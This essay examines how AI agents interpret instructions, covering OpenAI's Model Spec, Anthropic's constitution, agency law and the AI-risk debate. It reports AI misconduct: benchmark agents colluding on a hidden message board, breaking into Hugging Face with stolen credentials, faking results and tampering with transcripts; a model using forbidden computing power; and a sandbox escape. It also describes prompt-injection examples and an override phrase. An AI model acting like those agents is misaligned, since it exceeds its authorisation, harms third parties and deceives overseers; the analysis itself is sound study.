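OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

The Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels. "Root" rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system messages rank second, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. The lowest level is "guidelines", which are defaults that even a hint can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless somebody with authority delegates it to them.

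In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said that to apply this order, a model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. An instruction can conflict with the wording of a higher-level one or with its implied intent.

Suppose the company's system prompt tells the agent to "keep anything our auditors might need", and the user types "delete the old logs". The system prompt doesn't mention logs, but the daily files record who logged in and when. Auditors might well need that, so deleting the files would go against the company's intent. The agent should therefore keep the daily files even if it is certain that the user wanted them deleted. It can still delete the archived logs if they contain nothing auditors might need.

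The order determines whose wishes prevail, but the agent must still work out what those wishes are. Here it had to interpret "anything our auditors might need" before it could tell whether there was a conflict.

A rule's level also determines how a user can override it. She can override a guideline implicitly, for example by asking for a realistic pirate, in which case the model may swear. She has to override a user-level default explicitly. OpenAI's rule about controlling side effects, such as deleted files, used to be a root rule, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now user-level. "Delete everything but today's, don't back it up and don't ask" would presumably override it, while "delete the old logs, I'm in a hurry" would not. The change saddened thezvi, though he also relayed a Claude Opus model's assessment that it makes no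 practical difference, given what users could already do.

One related rule remains at root level. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. The rule is aimed at the kind of mistake Claude models made when they attacked real companies in what they took for an exercise. As thezvi points out, it is odd that the rule mentions only *side* effects, because when a user asks an agent to delete logs, the deletion is the main effect.

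### Text that argues about the rules

OpenAI also forbids its models from letting lower-ranking text influence how they interpret higher-ranking rules. The ban covers orders such as "ignore all previous instructions", moral appeals, and arguments about what the Model Spec really means. It addresses one of the more dangerous forms of circularity, in which a text leads the agent to change the rules it uses to judge that text.

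The ban is hard to apply because the same text may also contain facts. If a note in the log folder reads "the auditors' rule doesn't cover this folder", it is an argument about the rule, and the agent should disregard it. If the note reads "login records moved to another server in March", it is a factual claim, and if it is true, the auditors no longer need these files. An agent can't ignore every fact it finds in a file, but it can check this one by looking at the other server. It has no comparable way to check an opinion about what the rule covers.

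Role labels don't always show where a text came from, either. Under OpenAI's rules, unquoted text in a user's message has the user's authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in a productivity article and asks for a summary to send to her team. The article ends with a request to search her email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward the results to a stranger. According to the label, that request came from the user. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the strange request and forward nothing unless she asks again.

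In another example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki. This gives the page her authority, but an attacker has added an instruction there to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that an IT department is unlikely to want this, and check with her before it changes anything. In both examples, the right response depends on whether the user plausibly meant the model to act on those words.

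### Whether models keep to the order

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions, using two kinds of example. In one, they split a request into compatible parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the other, lower-level text conflicted with a higher-level instruction, and they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-level text.

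Tests in 2025 found that models often failed to follow the order of priority. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks. All the models did much worse when instructions conflicted than when they were compatible, and the best open model handled only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models simple demands that they couldn't satisfy together, such as two different formats for one answer. Models did not reliably follow the demand in the system prompt over the other one. They favoured certain kinds of demand regardless of where those demands appeared, and claims of expertise or social authority influenced them more than the role labels did.

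Those models are now old, and developers have worked on the problem since. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 mini on difficult conflicts and reported that its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's broader tests of how well models follow the whole Model Spec. The company admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the October version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

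A 94.1% success rate would still be low for an agent that works alone. If it met 20 such conflicts in a night and its errors were independent, it would have about a 30% chance of getting them all right. Most conflicts at work are easier than those in a test designed to defeat the model, so the real chance should be higher.

The tests don't measure whether a model can notice a conflict that isn't obvious. Their format demands openly contradict each other, so the model only has to pick one. An agent told to "keep anything our auditors might need" and "delete the old logs" will see the conflict only if it realises that auditors might need login records. A model with a perfect score on conflicting formats could miss this and delete those records.

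### Letter and spirit in the two documents

In the October version, OpenAI warns that a model that follows only the wording of its instructions fails in situations their author didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from that person. If the model thinks a user might change her mind on reflection, it may raise the point, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision she has made. So if an agent is asked to delete yesterday's log and finds traces of a break-in in it, it should tell the user first, then delete the log if she still wants that and the company's rules allow it.

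Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of OpenAI's new examples. In one, a user asks ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

In another example, a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate dessert, ChatGPT should check with him and place the order if he confirms he wants an exception. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, ChatGPT should order them without asking, because his instruction was about impulse orders. Alice's robot used the same reasoning to decide how far to trust her reward function.

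The same reasoning can be risky when the instruction is a safeguard. If a user says "always ask before you delete anything", an agent might decide that she wasn't thinking of temporary files, and delete some without asking. It would usually be right, but she may have made the rule broad because she didn't trust the agent to tell which files were temporary.

Several principles would support the answers to many of the new examples, and thezvi complains that the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline example supports his complaint, because honesty alone rules out inventing a death, whatever the user meant by "any means". The example therefore does little to show a model how to interpret that phrase. A harder example would give ChatGPT a truthful but embarrassing excuse that the user might not want it to mention.

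Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers the same topics with fewer procedures. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the person's deeper aims and the unstated standards they would expect. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its model to treat instructions in files and search results as information, not orders.

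An agent would read "delete the old logs" too literally if it deleted every file whose name ends in ".log", including one that a database needs to restart after a crash. It would read the request too liberally if it redesigned the company's logging system because the disk kept filling up. Anthropic also advises Claude that the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action, and that it should look for ways to keep working while it waits. An agent following this advice would probably delete the archived logs, keep the daily files and leave a question for the user. OpenAI's rules lead to much the same behaviour.

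The companies also explain how their models should interpret the documents. OpenAI tells its models to consider its broader goals, such as benefiting humanity, when they interpret the Model Spec, but never to pursue those goals directly. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's explanations and what Claude knows of the company's wider intentions.

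Anthropic may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity, and wants Claude to put them ahead of more general kinds of helpfulness. These guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. If one seems to, Claude has to consider whether it has misunderstood the guideline or the constitution, or whether Anthropic has made a mistake.

Several interpretations of a text may each be coherent, so coherence alone can't determine which one is right. Knowing the reason for an instruction helps more. Suppose a company tells an agent to "ask before deleting files". The agent can't tell from this whether it needs permission to empty a folder of duplicates. If the company adds "because we once lost a customer's only copy", the agent can see that deleting true duplicates is less of a concern, but that it should first check that the files are duplicates.

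### How the law treats a human agent

The law has rules for how people should interpret instructions when they act for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules, calling the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct state or imply, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, in light of the context.

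An administrator who knows that her manager calls everything before today "old" may delete the daily logs when he tells her to delete the old ones. A new colleague who doesn't know this has to interpret the instruction as a reasonable administrator would, and such a person would be unlikely to delete login records on a guess.

This standard suits an AI agent well. Under it, the soundness of an interpretation depends on what the agent knew at the time, not on how things turned out, which separates sound judgement from luck. The agent's private knowledge of the principal can outweigh common usage, and "I did what you said" is a poor excuse if the agent knew the principal meant something else.

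The means of enforcing the standard carry over less well to models. An employer can ask an administrator why she deleted the files, and can dismiss or sometimes sue her if she acted unreasonably. She knows this beforehand, so she has a reason of her own to ask before deleting them. A model has no job or money to lose, and the loss falls on the user or on one of the companies involved. Questioning a model is also less informative, since the reasons models gave in the shutdown experiments didn't fit the pattern of when they resisted.

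It is also unclear what a reasonable person "in the agent's position" would do if that position includes having lost Monday's conversation without knowing it. A sensible person who knew her memory had such gaps would ask more often than her colleagues, and perhaps an AI agent should too.

Before a company gives a model access to a server, it can try a thousand slight variations of the same request on it, which an employer can't do with a person. This is worth doing because a model that misunderstands a word like "old" will make the same mistake for every customer.

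### Whether models interpret written rules consistently

Contracts offer a way to test how well models fill in what a text leaves out. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, usually one about what should happen if some event occurred. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a realistic situation in which the hidden term would matter, then asked them to predict the term. People without legal training were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers predicted 59% of the terms correctly, and language models predicted 88%.

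The models used the wording of the particular contract as well as general expectations about such deals. When the researchers rewrote other terms to favour the opposite party, the predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one third from the contract's wording. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any group of people.

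A system prompt resembles a contract with missing terms. If it tells an agent to encrypt customer data, record every login and keep invoices for seven years, the agent can infer that the company would also want to keep its unmentioned audit records. The agent should be less sure about a company with unusual habits. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. This is a good starting point, but it will fail companies with unusual habits, which the contract results also give reason to worry about.

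Arbel and Hoffman argue that their results probably extend to many terms that the parties never wrote but might have. That is a large step, because every hidden term in the experiment had a correct answer that the parties had agreed on. If a company has never considered audit records, there may be no answer to recover. A model's 88% accuracy on hidden terms doesn't show that it can recognise when a question has no answer.

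Other legal scholars doubt that models interpret texts reliably. Arbel and Hoffman quote Jonathan Choi, who argues in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* that models' legal judgements are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. The two findings may be compatible. A long contract contains plenty of evidence about a missing term, so the wording of the question has little influence. When a model is asked what a single word covers, without any context, it has little evidence besides the wording of the question.

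The instruction "delete the old logs" doesn't define "old". A company could test its agent by asking "Is yesterday's log an old log?" in one session and "Is yesterday's log a current log?" in another. If the agent answers yes to both, its answer depends on how the question is worded, and it has no settled interpretation of "old".

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this concern to the rules that developers write for their models. The paper points out that legal systems limit disagreement about what rules mean, for example through appeals, while AI training has no comparable safeguards. It tests two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One remedy rewrites rules that a panel of interpreters disagree about, much as a government agency revises a regulation. The other adds instructions on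 how to interpret the rules, similar to the canons that judges use. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

Suppose a rule reads "avoid irreversible actions", and five interpreters split three to two on whether deleting a file with a week-old backup violates it. If a developer changed the rule to "don't delete a file unless a backup from today exists", all five would probably agree. Agreement matters because users can plan around a rule only if the agent applies it consistently. But interpreters can also agree on a misreading. If all five take "old logs" to mean archived logs at a company that uses the phrase for everything before today, comparing their interpretations won't reveal the error, and only people who know what the rule's author meant can detect it.

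### Detailed rules or broad judgement

OpenAI gives its models specific defaults because deriving every answer from general principles on the spot, though possible in theory, is impractical and makes behaviour harder to predict. Detailed rules also make it harder for someone to talk a model into an exception, and they make mistakes easier to find. If an agent's rule is to make a backup before deleting anything, a company can search its command history for violations, but someone would have to review each case to find out whether the agent "used good judgement".

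Anthropic accepts that rules have such advantages and imposes a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement. Claude's earlier constitution focused instead on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). One of Anthropic's arguments is that a narrow rule can teach a model a bad general lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even to people whom this doesn't serve, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The inoculation experiments make this worry plausible, because the broader behaviour of a model in those experiments depended on what its training seemed to imply about the model itself.

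The choice between a detailed rule and a model's own judgement depends partly on how often cases arise that the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose the rule gives the right result in 99% of foreseen cases and 40% of unforeseen ones, while the model's judgement is right in 96% of both. The rule then does better as long as unforeseen cases make up less than about 5% of the total. If they make up 10%, the rule is right only about 93% of the time. Agents that take on longer and more varied work will meet more unforeseen cases, which favours judgement. But the model has to acquire judgement that reliable, and a developer can't easily verify its accuracy in cases that nobody has thought of.

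OpenAI has moved somewhat towards relying on judgement. In October it removed most of its detailed rules on style, on the grounds that the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences, but it kept strict limits on what agents may do. For example, before ChatGPT books a business trip to London, it must propose a budget and a deadline. Once the user agrees, it may not exceed them, even if that would be in the user's interest. thezvi nevertheless thinks the gap between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

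It makes sense to divide the work between rules and judgement according to how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent chooses the wrong tone, the user can correct it with one more message, so a strict rule about tone adds little. A permanent deletion can't be undone, so a company can accept a rule that is sometimes too cautious, such as "never permanently delete a file unless the user has seen its name on a list". The agent would still need judgement to decide which logs belong on the list, but if it misunderstood "old", the user could spot yesterday's file there and take it off.

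## Whether a system that understands an instruction will act on it

Having a user approve a list of files before deletion protects her if the agent misunderstands "old", but not if it knows she wants yesterday's log kept and deletes it anyway. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether a very intelligent machine could behave like that. Some hold that a system clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant by their instructions, so the feared disasters make no sense. Others agree that it would know what people meant, but see no reason why it would do it.

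### The nanny with the dopamine drip

The dispute grew out of thought experiments about badly chosen goals. In one, programmers tell a powerful AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In another, an AI that learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *perverse instantiation*, which means that the system achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who stated it.

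Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories contradict themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be a threat, the AI must be so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. An AI that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
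3. When it proposes the drip, its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind. This is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.
4. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusion as beyond error, an attitude Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. No coherent intelligence could keep this attitude while knowing that it makes mistakes. An AI that carried out the plan would therefore not be intelligent enough to be a threat.

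Loosemore expects that an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be more like a human mind, in which a great many weak constraints act together and no single goal statement can override the rest.

ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a shorter version of the argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He says a system that single-mindedly made paperclips, oblivious to the goal of not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. This second claim is a prediction about engineers, so it could be true even if he is wrong about intelligence.

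### Knowing without caring

People who take the thought experiments seriously usually accept that the AI would understand its makers. Their reply can also be set out in steps:

1. An intelligent system will model people accurately, including what they meant by their instructions.
2. It chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
3. What people meant is one more fact about the world, and it affects the choice only if the goal refers to it.
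4. People have to give the system its goal before it is intelligent enough to tell them what they should have asked for.
5. If they get the goal wrong, the system may later understand their mistake perfectly and carry on.

*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the third step with an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. The AI can fully understand what human happiness is and how much people value it. It can also rewrite its own code, but it would only do so in ways that lead to more cubes, so it wouldn't make itself pursue happiness. The page compares the AI to a skilled driver who doesn't want to go where her passengers want to go.

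Loosemore quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that programmers who try to solve this problem by making "do what we mean" the AI's goal can get the code for that goal wrong too. If the code tells the AI to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, for example, the AI might achieve this best by rewiring their brains.

Loosemore finds it odd that an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before checking. This is a good objection to the example as he retells it, because a rule to wait for approval should also cover any step taken to obtain the approval. But the programmers have to give the AI that rule, and "maximise their satisfaction" is a different rule. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar failure in an imaginary machine that brings about whichever future scores best on its user's specification. The machine has an emergency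 button for regret, and any future in which the user presses it scores terribly. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it, which satisfies the specification.

### The premise in dispute

Loosemore's argument depends on what the programmers' protest is evidence of. Suppose an agent's goal is to do what the user meant by "delete the old logs". It concludes that she meant everything except today's file, and she protests. Her protest is strong evidence that the agent misread her, so it should stop, and ignoring her would be bad reasoning. Alice's robot, which treated its reward function as evidence of what she wanted, could respond in the same way if she objected.

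Suppose another agent's goal is an empty log folder. It learns from the same protest that the user is upset and may try to interfere. It can accept that any of its factual beliefs might be wrong and still delete the files, because its goal is not a belief and her protest cannot show it to be false. Loosemore's contradiction arises only for an agent whose goal is to do what the user intends.

A more careful version of his argument is that a system that drew such absurd conclusions about human happiness would presumably draw absurd conclusions about other things too, so people could outwit it. This would be persuasive if the drip came from a reasoning error. But an agent whose goal is an empty folder, or as many cubes as possible, has made no error that would impair its other reasoning.

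Each side is right about a different kind of system. Understanding what people mean is nearly enough to serve them if the system's goal is to do what they intend, but it doesn't help them if the goal is to satisfy their literal wording. The thought experiments mostly assume that someone writes the goal down as a formula, which nobody does for a language model. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and then have to find out what the trained model pursues. It might pursue what users mean, what their words say, or whatever scores well with a grader, or it might have a collection of habits that usually coincide with all three.

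### Barnett's argument about language models

By 2023, language models could follow ordinary requests quite sensibly, and some people thought this should have changed the debate. Barnett (2023) addressed this argument to MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He stresses that he is not claiming MIRI expected AI systems never to understand human values.

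Barnett's claim is about *value identification*, which means obtaining something that can tell people the value of any outcome. He explains that an AI could understand human values without providing this, because it might lie or stay silent. Yudkowsky had expected value identification to be hard, mainly because human values are complex. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to achieving it, because it would openly say which outcomes were good or bad and could judge them nearly as well as an average person.

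If he is right, the fourth step of the reply to Loosemore is doubtful. That step assumes that by the time a machine can explain what people should have asked for, it will be too powerful to change. But GPT-4 could explain a good deal about human values while its developers could still retrain it at will. Developers can also use such understanding in training, by having one model grade another's replies.

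Critics answered that understanding was never the hard part, and that a model can know what people value without caring about it. This doesn't answer Barnett, who had already separated understanding from value identification. One could also reply with a stronger version of his argument, that language models carry out the instructions people intend as well as understanding them. This is largely true for everyday requests, and it is the best evidence that training can make a model act on what people mean.

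A model's approximate judgement of plans can work well until a system searches hard for the plan that scores highest. Suppose the model judges plans correctly except for one in a thousand, which it wrongly rates as the best imaginable. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of encountering one of these errors, while an agent that considers ten thousand is almost certain to encounter one and choose it. The model's judgement is equally good in both cases, so testing it on ordinary plans would give little warning.

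Others doubt that good behaviour extends beyond the situations a model was trained for. They think a model acts on what users mean where training has rewarded it for doing so, but may not when something else would be rewarded more. Barnett's evidence can't settle this, because it comes mainly from requests where doing what the user meant was also the way to do well.

### Knowing violations

Models can state the right reading of an instruction and then act against it. In the experiments on missing tasks, one model wrote that two phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone in a drawer. The link between its reasoning and its action seems weak, since using the drawer gave it no advantage.

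In other cases, the system gains something by breaking an instruction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has highlighted an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of credit for an online service. The model recognised that using other computing power would violate the task's instructions, but it found some for free online, used it and passed. A clearer instruction would have achieved little, because the model already understood that it was breaking the rules.

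Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests a possible source of such behaviour. They studied models that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning but not yet safety training. When pleasing the grader meant going against the user or developer, these models increasingly chose to please the grader. This shows that training can pull a model's behaviour away from its principal's wishes, though it doesn't show that a wish to please the grader caused any particular violation.

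A system can break a rule without knowingly violating what its principal wants. In one case, an OpenAI model exploited a weakness in its test environment to post its work publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to report only through Slack, a messaging service. The benchmark's instructions conflicted with OpenAI's. Escaping from the test environment is hard to excuse, but the model may have posted the work because it was trying to follow the benchmark's instructions.

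### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on AI systems knowingly violating instructions comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a secret "flag". Several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the safety organisation METR and the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

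Each agent's instructions named one vulnerability that it had to use, and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. But ExploitGym estimates that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues explain that the impossible tasks were unintentional, since it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

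OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for the others in a system they all used to install software, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the system to exchange messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most or all of the others were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

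The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make a flag seem legitimate. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag it had calculated.

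This search led to the attack. Some agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, and on 11 July they found a way in. Over 90% of the 533 agents then using the message board joined the attack, and about 700 took part overall. Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents stopped running, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

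An AI analysis of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gives an idea of their motives. An agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
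| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

### What the agents wrote about permission

Many of the agents said explicitly that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found no agent, in the transcripts they checked for this, that thought the attack or any other form of cheating was an intended part of the task. By contrast, the Claude models that attacked real companies in an exercise had at least sometimes persuaded themselves that the companies were part of the exercise.

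That finding rests on 10 to 30 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators had. Even if they had drawn 30 at random and found no agent that believed it had permission, the true share of such agents could be as high as about 10%, or 70 of the 700 attackers. With 10 transcripts, it could be as high as about 26%, or 180 attackers. The transcripts are good evidence that many agents knew they were out of bounds, but they can't show that all of them did.

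The investigators also relied on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Copies of the same model had joined the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that this made the agents look better than they were. That bias should make the model more likely to report that an agent believed it had permission, so the fact that no such case turned up is somewhat stronger evidence that there were none.

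A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so raised serious ethical risks. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, from an account it had no right to use, but first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was never sent.

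But such concerns rarely had much effect. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. One dismissed the idea because reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell.

The agents also worked for more than their own scores. Some ran experiments that would likely ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. One ended its run early with much of its budget unspent, after other agents had pressed it to make the sacrifice. Many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some wrote of helping their "peers" or obeying the "collective".

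Agents on the board gave one another assignments, and Wijk and colleagues note that some agents may have taken these as instructions. That makes it less clear that they knowingly disobeyed their only principal. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent could therefore have understood what OpenAI wanted and still been mistaken about whose wishes it should follow. Messages from other agents have no authority under OpenAI's published rules, so the board could not give consent to the agent that asked it for permission to send an email.

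### The letter and spirit of the prompt

Soon after the attack became public, some security experts said that the models had just done what OpenAI asked. One commentator replied that the models had broken both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. Another argued the opposite as devil's advocate, to show how much an instruction leaves open. Both commentators relied on ExploitGym's public prompt, because OpenAI hadn't published the one it used.

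The public prompt tells the agent to analyse a program, interact with its server and develop ways of exploiting it. It says that "the final exploit must rely on the given vulnerability", and that success through an unrelated technique doesn't count. The first commentator thought this fixed both the target and the method, so an attack on another company was obviously not part of the task.

The devil's advocate pointed out that the restrictions apply to the *final* exploit, not to how the agent arrives at it. On a literal reading, which the writer admitted is pedantic, the prompt would allow an agent to break into Hugging Face, find a working exploit there and submit it.

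This reading of the prompt's wording is hard to fault, but it doesn't cover what most of these agents were trying to do. When the task was impossible, no amount or method of research would let an agent submit an exploit that relied on the given vulnerability. The agent was trying to submit a flag obtained some other way and make it look legitimate, which breaks the restriction on the final exploit even on the narrowest reading.

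A writer playing devil's advocate argued that a model making a reasonable attempt to follow the spirit of the prompt could have done almost anything. Hacking consists largely of using things in ways nobody intended, and organisers of human hacking contests have to state explicitly that their own equipment is off limits. On this argument, someone who asks for a hack can't rely on the usual assumption that an assistant won't commit crimes. The writer added that testers want to learn the most alarming things a model can do, so a model that held back could be hiding its abilities from them. The writer didn't claim that the models had reasoned this way.

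The general point is sound, and a better prompt would have named the systems in scope. But the agents' own records count against applying it here. Under the American law of agency, an agent who knows what the principal means can't rely on what the words might have meant, and many of these agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. They also spent days trying to disguise their methods. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. An agent that believed its testers wanted a creative solution would have had no need to hide it from the scorer.

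The first commentator also warned against judging OpenAI's alignment methods by the attack, since the company hadn't said how it had trained the models. The investigation only partly answered that question. OpenAI had not removed the usual refusals from the research model, but it withheld some details of the model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol was the public model with its filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. The attack is much clearer evidence that OpenAI failed to contain and monitor its agents.

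### Telling the explanations apart

An agent may do something its principal doesn't want for three broad reasons. It may have misread what she wanted. It may have read her correctly but been indifferent to her wishes. Or it may have given her wishes some weight but given more to a competing aim.

A small formula shows how they differ. Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to the action being unwanted, and *w* the weight it gives to the principal's wishes. Let *B* be the good the action does her if she wants it, *D* the harm it does her if she doesn't, and *G* what the agent gains from it for any other aim. The agent acts if the following total is above zero:

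G + w × [(1 − q) × B − q × D]

Suppose an agent is about to delete yesterday's log, which the user wants to keep. Let G be 3, perhaps because an automatic grader rewards free disk space, and let B and D both be 10. An agent that misreads the user might have a w of 1 and a q of 0.1. An indifferent agent has a w of 0, whatever it believes. An agent with a competing aim might have a w of 0.2 and a q of 0.95. The total is positive for all three, so each deletes the file, and the deletion alone doesn't show which kind of agent did it. But the totals respond differently when an experimenter changes the situation.

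| Situation | Misreading | Indifference | Competing aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 3 | 1.2 |
| The user says plainly that she wants the file kept (q = 0.95) | −6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| The agent gains nothing from deleting it (G = 0) | 8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Losing the file would do three times the harm (D = 30) | 9 | 3 | −2.6 |

Telling the agent what the user wants stops only an agent that misread her. Removing the reward takes away the other two agents' reason to delete the file, but the agent that misread her still deletes it as a favour. Increasing the harm stops only the agent that weighs her wishes against something else. No single change distinguishes all three agents, so an experimenter needs more than one.

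Real experiments are harder to interpret. Greater harm may also correct a misreading, because it is a clue that the user wouldn't want the file deleted. A plain statement of her wishes can mislead the experimenter, because an agent that cares only about its score may take the statement as a hint about what the grader will penalize. It would then stop deleting files and look as if it had merely misunderstood. To rule this out, the experimenter has to separate the user from the grader, for example by making it clear to the agent that the grader rewards free space and will never check which files are gone. Coding tests that contradict the written task also separate the two, since an agent can pass them only by doing what the user said not to do. These tests measure how often a model breaks the rules, and asking the same model separately what the user wanted helps show whether it knew.

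In the Hugging Face records, the agents' own words suggest that q was high for many of them, so misreading is a poor explanation of what they did. The agent that wouldn't restart or delete machines and the one that accepted the veto on its email both changed course when a step seemed worse than the rest. An agent with a competing aim behaves this way, which suggests that these two were not wholly indifferent. Indifference and a strong competing aim are equally good explanations for the hundreds that never expressed hesitation in writing.

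OpenAI could narrow this down by rerunning the test with the same impossible tasks but giving full marks for a correct report that a task couldn't be done. If the agents then left other companies alone, the original agents probably attacked in order to pass. If they attacked anyway, it would look more likely that the original agents were trying to help other agents or had a habit of acquiring access. But an agent that left Hugging Face alone might still be indifferent to what OpenAI wanted, so the experimenters would also need a test that kept the original reward and varied how much harm the attack would do. They could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model behind most of the attack is harder to study, because the investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
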